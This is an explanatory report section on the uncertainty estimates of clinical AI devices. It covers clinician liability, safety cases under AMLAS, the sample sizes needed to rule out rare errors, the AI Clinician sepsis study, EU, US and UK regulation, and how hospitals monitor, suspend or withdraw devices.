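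In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues argue that some of the uncertainty professionals face can't be expressed as a number (summarised under the same title by Flynn, 2025). They distinguish uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which a probability can often express, from "hermeneutic" uncertainty, which arises when a situation has several legitimate interpretations that depend on culture, ethics or context.

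For example, a doctor may suspect that a patient is suffering domestic abuse. Software may assess the symptoms with high confidence and miss the social circumstances. The doctor also has to judge whether asking certain questions could put the patient in danger, and a percentage would make that judgment seem clearer than it is. Delacroix and colleagues would prefer the software to prompt the doctor to consider the social context and ask open-ended questions. They want professions to decide together which kinds of uncertainty software should express and in what words, instead of leaving this to engineers.

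One objection to unquantified warnings is that nobody can test them. If software attaches "consider the social context" to every record, no outcome can prove it wrong. An evaluator can compare a stated risk of 20% with the outcomes of 100 patients given that estimate, but the warning includes no frequency to check. Vague warnings also protect the developer, who can point to them after any mistake.

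This reply is right about calibration, but researchers can still test what a prompt does. They could randomly assign clinics to use it, then count how many doctors ask about abuse, how many patients disclose it and get help, and how many patients find the questions distressing. They could also check how often the prompt appears when experienced doctors consider it irrelevant. Delacroix and colleagues therefore make a good case for prompts on questions of interpretation. But a prompt cannot replace a probability when an outcome will eventually show whether the prediction was right, as with a tumour or a blood pressure.

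### Responsibility for advice that a clinician could not check

Suppose software estimates a patient's blood pressure at 146 mmHg, with a 95% interval from 140.1 to 151.9, and a doctor prescribes a drug to lower it. The true pressure was 132, and the patient faints and breaks a hip. The software's 95% intervals turn out to contain the true value only 80% of the time, which the doctor could not have known. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) warn that clinicians may be held legally responsible for following software's recommendations, even though they have little control over the software and little understanding of how it works.

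Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, similarly conclude that courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects, because of how negligence law works there. Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns* reports the same warning from the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing.

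Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that the standard of care for doctors comes from the Bolam test. A doctor meets it if a responsible group of fellow professionals would have done the same. For new software, there may be no settled practice to compare with. A doctor may be accused of accepting wrong advice that others would have checked, or of overruling correct advice that others would have followed.

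Matching responsibility to what each party could have checked would be fairer. The doctor could have confirmed the reading with a cuff before starting long-term treatment but, even as the final decision-maker, didn't have the developer's data. Only the developer could have tested the coverage of the intervals before selling the device. The hospital decided whether staff had cuffs and the time to use them.

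A stated uncertainty changes how blame is divided between developer and clinician, because a doctor who ignores a clear and well-tested warning bears more of it than one who got no warning. This gives developers a reason to flag too many patients, since each flag moves work and blame to the clinician. A hospital can guard against this by agreeing in advance on the share of patients the software may flag and the highest acceptable error rate among the rest.

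To settle disputes fairly, the hospital also needs to record, for each decision, the software version, the prediction and uncertainty shown on the screen, the clinician's own first opinion if they gave one, and the reason for accepting or overruling the advice. If the record holds only the final diagnosis and a signature, an investigator can't tell whether the doctor ignored a warning or never received one.

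## Evidence and approval before clinical use, and monitoring after it

Clinicians can't check a device's stated uncertainty themselves. Somebody has to check it beforehand and set out the evidence so that a hospital or regulator can find its weak points. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as an organised set of reasons, each backed by evidence, for believing that a system will be safe when people use it for a particular purpose and in a particular setting.

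AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns machine learning. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a template with a main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given, so developers can follow it perfectly and still produce an unsafe device if the hospital tolerates too many errors.

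### Six parts of one claim

Nobody can test a developer's claim that "when this device reports high confidence, clinicians may rely on it for this use" until its terms are defined. For the blood-pressure sensor, the use could be deciding whether an adult outpatient's systolic pressure is above 140 mmHg. "High confidence" could mean a stated probability of at least 99%, and "rely on" could mean acting without a confirming cuff measurement. The claim would then be that fewer than 1% of these high-confidence readings are wrong. An estimate of 146 mmHg with a standard deviation of 3 would not qualify, because it gives a probability of only 98%. With the same standard deviation, the estimate would have to be at least 147.

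The claim holds only if all six of these subclaims do:

| Subclaim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use: clinics use the device for the patients and decision it was tested on | Written description of patients, setting, device version and action | Wards use it for patients in shock |
| Data: the recordings represent these patients and have accurate reference values | Patient counts by group, list of sensors, checks of the reference cuff | Almost all recordings come from healthy volunteers |
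| Calibration by group: under 1% of high-confidence readings are wrong in every group | Results for each group, from patients the developers never saw | 4% are wrong among people with dark skin |
| Shift: confidence falls when the signal or patient is unfamiliar | Tests with loose sensors and at other hospitals | A loose sensor still gives high-confidence readings |
| Referral: every other reading leads to a safe next step | Share referred, waiting times, availability of cuffs | Staff treat "no result" as normal |
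| Human role: clinicians use the confidence label as intended | Trials with the staff who will use the device | Clinicians also act on low-confidence readings |

The intended use determines how strong the other evidence must be. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of cancer-screening software, the safety requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician examines the output. If a nurse always confirms the sensor's reading with a blood-pressure cuff, an error rate of 5% may be tolerable. Automation bias can weaken a human check, however, so the developer must allow for it before relying on the nurse's confirmation.

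AMLAS requires developers to specify the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which the same eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. Poor reference labels can therefore make a model look worse than it is, or hide its mistakes.

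Skin tone matters for a pulse sensor because the light has to pass through the skin. Harris and colleagues report that models could guess a person's skin type on a six-step scale from the pulse signal alone. The best model was exactly right for 55% of people and within one step for 96%. Being within one step is a loose standard, since a guess near the middle of the scale covers three of the six types. But the developer still has good reason to check calibration separately by skin tone.

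AMLAS also requires a final set of test data that the development team never sees, and a log of how the testers kept it hidden. For a more critical device, the testers may need to work in a separate team or organisation. The developers must write down the assumptions behind their results, check during use that those assumptions still hold, and decide what the system will do if one fails. For the sensor, one assumption might be good skin contact, and the system might withhold the reading if contact is lost.

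A hospital can test some of this safely in shadow mode, where the software makes predictions about real patients but clinicians don't use them. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) analyses the hazards of a sepsis predictor for premature babies that was running this way in a Dutch hospital. Shadow mode can reveal missing data or too many alarms, but the hospital needs a supervised trial to learn what clinicians would do with the predictions.

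### How many patients it takes to rule out a rare error

Suppose the sensor gives high-confidence readings for *n* independent test patients and none is wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A flawless test on 300 patients shows that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 patients. Any errors raise the number needed:

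| Errors in the test | Upper bound | Patients needed to show under 1% | Patients needed to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

The developer has to choose the number of patients in advance. Adding patients after each error until the bound drops below 1% would give a bad device several chances to pass.

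A good device can easily fail a small test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no errors in 300 patients. With 1,050 patients and up to five errors allowed, the chance of passing rises to about 57%. A developer who expects a few errors should therefore plan a test much larger than the minimum.

These numbers apply to each group for which the developer makes the claim. Six skin types and three age bands make 18 groups, which would need 5,400 patients in total even if the sensor never made an error. All of them must have received a high-confidence reading, so if only 30% of patients do, the developer has to recruit about 18,000. A developer who can't recruit that many can make the claim for fewer groups or accept a higher error rate, but should state these limits.

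Repeated readings from one person don't count as separate patients. The atrial fibrillation test by Bench and colleagues, for example, had only 24 people, five of them without the condition. If a detector had classified all 24 people correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would still have been about 12%, and 45% for people without atrial fibrillation. (With so few people, the exact formula gives slightly lower bounds than 3/*n*.)

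### A safety case for sepsis treatment

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Researchers at Imperial College London trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices tend to lead to a reward, in this case survival for 90 days. The developers wrote in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

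Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the system. They had no agreed correct dose to test against, because, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains, doctors still debate the balance between fluids and vasopressors. They used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that would usually be dangerous. Then they counted how often clinicians had taken each one in an American intensive-care database:

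| Dangerous decision | Decision points where it could occur | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid, and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

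Clinicians took one of the four dangerous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. Festor and colleagues retrained the system with a penalty for each dangerous decision, and the count fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. At more than four-fifths of the decision points, none of the four decisions was possible. Where at least one was possible, the clinicians took one about 14% of the time and the retrained system recommended one about 12% of the time.

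This is useful evidence that developers can turn a named hazard into a requirement and train a system to meet it, but weak evidence that the system is safe. Festor and colleagues report the counts for the data they used in training, whereas AMLAS requires separate test data. They also tested only the four hazards they had penalised, and a finished system would need to handle many others, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure.

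The clinicians' decisions are also an uncertain benchmark. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of these decisions were probably deliberate, for example when a patient with bleeding around the brain needed high blood pressure. The records may also include dying patients whose low blood pressure clinicians chose not to treat. A system that makes fewer of these decisions may therefore be avoiding mistakes, or it may be missing cases where the decision was justified. The study did not assess whether patients would have done better.

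Festor and colleagues did not cover data management or testing in the clinic, and they left uncertainty estimates to future work. Their safety case therefore can't support a claim about what clinicians may do when the system reports high confidence. AMLAS was also not entirely suited to their system, because Hawkins and colleagues designed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples.

### Validation, ethics and misuse in the QUMPHY guide

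Harris and colleagues advise manufacturers to choose a validation test according to how clinicians will use the prediction. Besides global and individual reliability, they define "local reliability", measured over a subset such as recordings with a weak signal. They conclude that no robust metrics exist for individual reliability.

For now, the guide recommends testing local and group reliability across a range of model settings, then choosing the settings that best balance reliability and accuracy. It leaves to future work the confidence thresholds for keeping or discarding an estimate. A manufacturer therefore can't use the guide to define "high confidence", and the manufacturer's safety case can support claims only about groups of readings.

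The guide's ethics chapter covers consent, privacy, transparency and bias by sex, age and skin tone. The QUMPHY project used existing or simulated recordings, so it did not expose new participants to risk. An outside ethics advisor wrote two reports for the project. Harris and colleagues do not intend its results to inform decisions in direct clinical practice. A manufacturer can use the methods but can't cite the benchmark results as evidence that its own device is safe.

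Harris and colleagues discuss misuse, including using the project's outputs for purposes that nobody has validated. Their main safeguard is to publish the code and training procedures and describe the limits of the data. This helps outsiders find mistakes, but it doesn't stop a company from putting a published network into a product. They also describe developers, researchers and clinicians as collectively responsible for the results. A hospital needs to assign responsibility more specifically, because when everyone shares it, each may expect someone else to act.

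### Promises and checklists

In March 2026, Kelly proposed in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* that hospitals treat trust in a model as three testable promises. These promises would form an agreement about evidence and oversight, not a legal contract that settles liability.

| Promise | Evidence | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stated probabilities match outcomes | Accuracy and calibration for the whole population | Results differ materially from those at deployment |
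| Scope and equity: the model works for the people it is meant for | The same results for each group | A group's results differ materially |
| Shift and uncertainty: the model shows when a case is unfamiliar and hands it over | Entropy or abstention rate, and the logarithmic score | These measures differ materially |

The proposal's strength is that it specifies who must act. The vendor would produce the evidence, and the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer would verify it every year, after each update and when the patient mix changes. A breach could lead to recalibration, retraining, the exclusion of a group or suspension.

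If a breach is defined as calibration getting worse after launch, a model that starts out badly calibrated and stays equally bad never triggers one, so a hospital also needs fixed limits on calibration error. The entropy of the model's predictions and its abstention rate can also stay the same when the patient population changes, in which case monitoring them gives no warning.

Kelly illustrates the promises with PrISM, his prototype for screening referrals, built with data from 1,068 patients of a Danish online mental health service. In one version of the safeguard, the model withholds its recommendation when uncertainty exceeds the 95th percentile seen in validation. Kelly names the logarithmic score as the measure of uncertainty, but that score can't be calculated until the true answer is known. The score can support a later audit, but the decision to withhold needs a measure available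 at the time of prediction, such as entropy.

A checklist's total score can also mislead. Eniolade scored the five kidney-disease models on eight criteria, worth up to two points each, including discrimination, calibration and coverage at the second hospital. None scored more than 4 out of 16. Every model received two of its points automatically because the code was public. Four earned two more for naming exactly one diagnosis for at least 70% of the Boston patients, although their lists contained the right diagnosis less than a quarter of the time. In a safety case, public code couldn't make up for failed calibration, because each subclaim has to hold.

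Reporting guidelines have the narrower purpose of helping readers judge a study by specifying what researchers should report. A fully reported study can still show that a model is unsafe. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test prediction models, DECIDE-AI covers early evaluation in the clinic, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

### Legal requirements in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, including medical devices with AI that an outside body must assess before sale. These duties were due to apply to such devices from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, changed the timetable. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

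According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The rules for a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, apply from 2 December 2027. Manufacturers must meanwhile comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

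One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A manufacturer that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The articles most relevant to uncertainty estimates are:

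- **Article 13** requires information that helps users interpret the output and use the system properly.
- **Article 14** requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output.
- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and obliges the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics.
- **Article 72** requires the provider to monitor performance after sale.

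None of them requires an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. A manufacturer could use one to help meet the duties on interpretation and oversight, but it could also declare only average accuracy.

A European Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 could change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* describes the proposal, which would revise the medical device rules and the Act's list of regulated products. A manufacturer planning for 2028 should follow the proposal as well as the new deadline.

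In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval in advance for certain changes to a device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how it will test them and what effects they may have. As Kelly summarises the guidance, the plan should specify performance metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, and the manufacturer should not make a change that fails them. The supporting data should represent the intended patients. Kelly's summary lists no requirement for individual uncertainty estimates. In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance that covers AI-enabled devices from design to monitoring. FDA guidance contains recommendations and is not legally binding.

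In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched the AI Airlock in 2024, a regulatory sandbox in which the agency works with a few developers on problems that existing rules handle poorly. One pilot project concerned a service for detecting drift in the performance of AI products in hospitals. The Airlock can inform later guidance, but it doesn't require any manufacturer to report uncertainty. Separate rules that took effect in June 2025 strengthened manufacturers' duties to monitor devices after sale in Great Britain.

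| Source | Status | Uncertainty estimate for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk rules for medical devices from August 2028 | Not required |
| FDA change control plans, as summarised by Kelly | Guidance on plans that manufacturers submit | Not mentioned |
| AI Airlock | Test programme | Not required |
| AMLAS | Voluntary method | Suggested as one way to monitor a system |
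| Harris and colleagues | Voluntary guide | Considered essential |
| Kelly | Proposal | Needed for the third promise |

A hospital can't assume that approval means a model's uncertainty estimates have been tested. It can make testing a condition of purchase and ask for the results for each patient group.

### Monitoring after approval

A model needs to be tested at each hospital, even if it is already widely used. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals had adopted before an independent validation found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis (sensitivity 33%) and that about seven of every eight alerts were false (positive predictive value 12%).

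Some signs of trouble are visible at once, while others take years:

| What the hospital can monitor | When it is available | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data, signal quality, patients' ages | Immediately | A change in the inputs |
| Share of high-confidence, uncertain and withheld results | Immediately | A change in the model's behaviour |
| How often clinicians overrule the advice | Within days | Distrust or suspected errors |
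| Confirmed diagnoses | Weeks to years | Errors and poor calibration |

The first three can prompt an investigation, but only confirmed diagnoses show whether high-confidence results are right. For a ten-year heart disease risk, most software versions would be replaced before the full outcome was known. A hospital can check earlier events, such as heart attacks within one year, as long as it compares them with a one-year prediction.

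Patients whom the model clears are the hardest to follow. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people, of whom 250 are ill. It flags 1,000 people, including 200 who are ill, and clears 9,000, including the other 50. If the hospital tests only those flagged, it finds 200 cases and no misses, so sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is 80%. If 10 of the 50 missed patients return within a year, the apparent sensitivity is still 95%.

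The hospital can correct this by testing a random sample of the patients the software cleared. Misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. If 600 tests find three ill patients, the estimate is 45 misses among the 9,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 131, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 96%. The hospital can learn more from the same number of tests by sampling more people close to the threshold and weighting each result by the number of patients it represents. Linking records to a cancer registry, where one exists, can also find patients diagnosed elsewhere.

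Treatment can distort the outcomes too. Suppose a model correctly predicts that some patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and doctors prescribe a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20% have a heart attack, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. If the developer recalibrates the model to predict 20%, and doctors only treat patients with a predicted risk of at least 25%, similar patients will go untreated in future even though their risk without treatment is still 40%. The developer must take treatment into account before recalibrating.

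Recalibrating a model changes the device, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage after every update, including testing the new version in the system around it. The hospital needs to run this test on new patients, separate from those used for the recalibration. It should also check that the change hasn't made the results worse for any smaller group of patients.

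### When to suspend or withdraw a device

The hospital should set triggers for suspension before it sees the results, or it may find reasons to excuse each bad one. Suppose that each quarter it compares 500 high-confidence sensor readings, all from different patients, with a cuff. At the promised limit of 1%, it should see about five errors. Two possible triggers would work as follows:

| Errors among 500 readings | Action | Chance if the true error rate is 1% | Chance if it has risen to 3% |
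|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Investigate | about 3% | about 93% |
| 12 or more | Suspend the high-confidence label | about 0.5% | about 82% |

A quarterly total can hide errors concentrated in one group, so the hospital should also add up the results for each group over several quarters. Some events should trigger a review even if they happen only once, such as a serious injury after a high-confidence error or the introduction of a sensor that nobody has tested with the model.

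During a suspension, the hospital could keep using the device but switch off the high-confidence label and confirm every reading with a cuff, or it could stop using the device only for the affected group. If a faulty batch of sensors caused the problem, replacing them and repeating the test may be enough. If nobody can find the cause, the hospital should withdraw the device. It can do so safely only if it has kept enough cuffs and staff who are used to relying on them.
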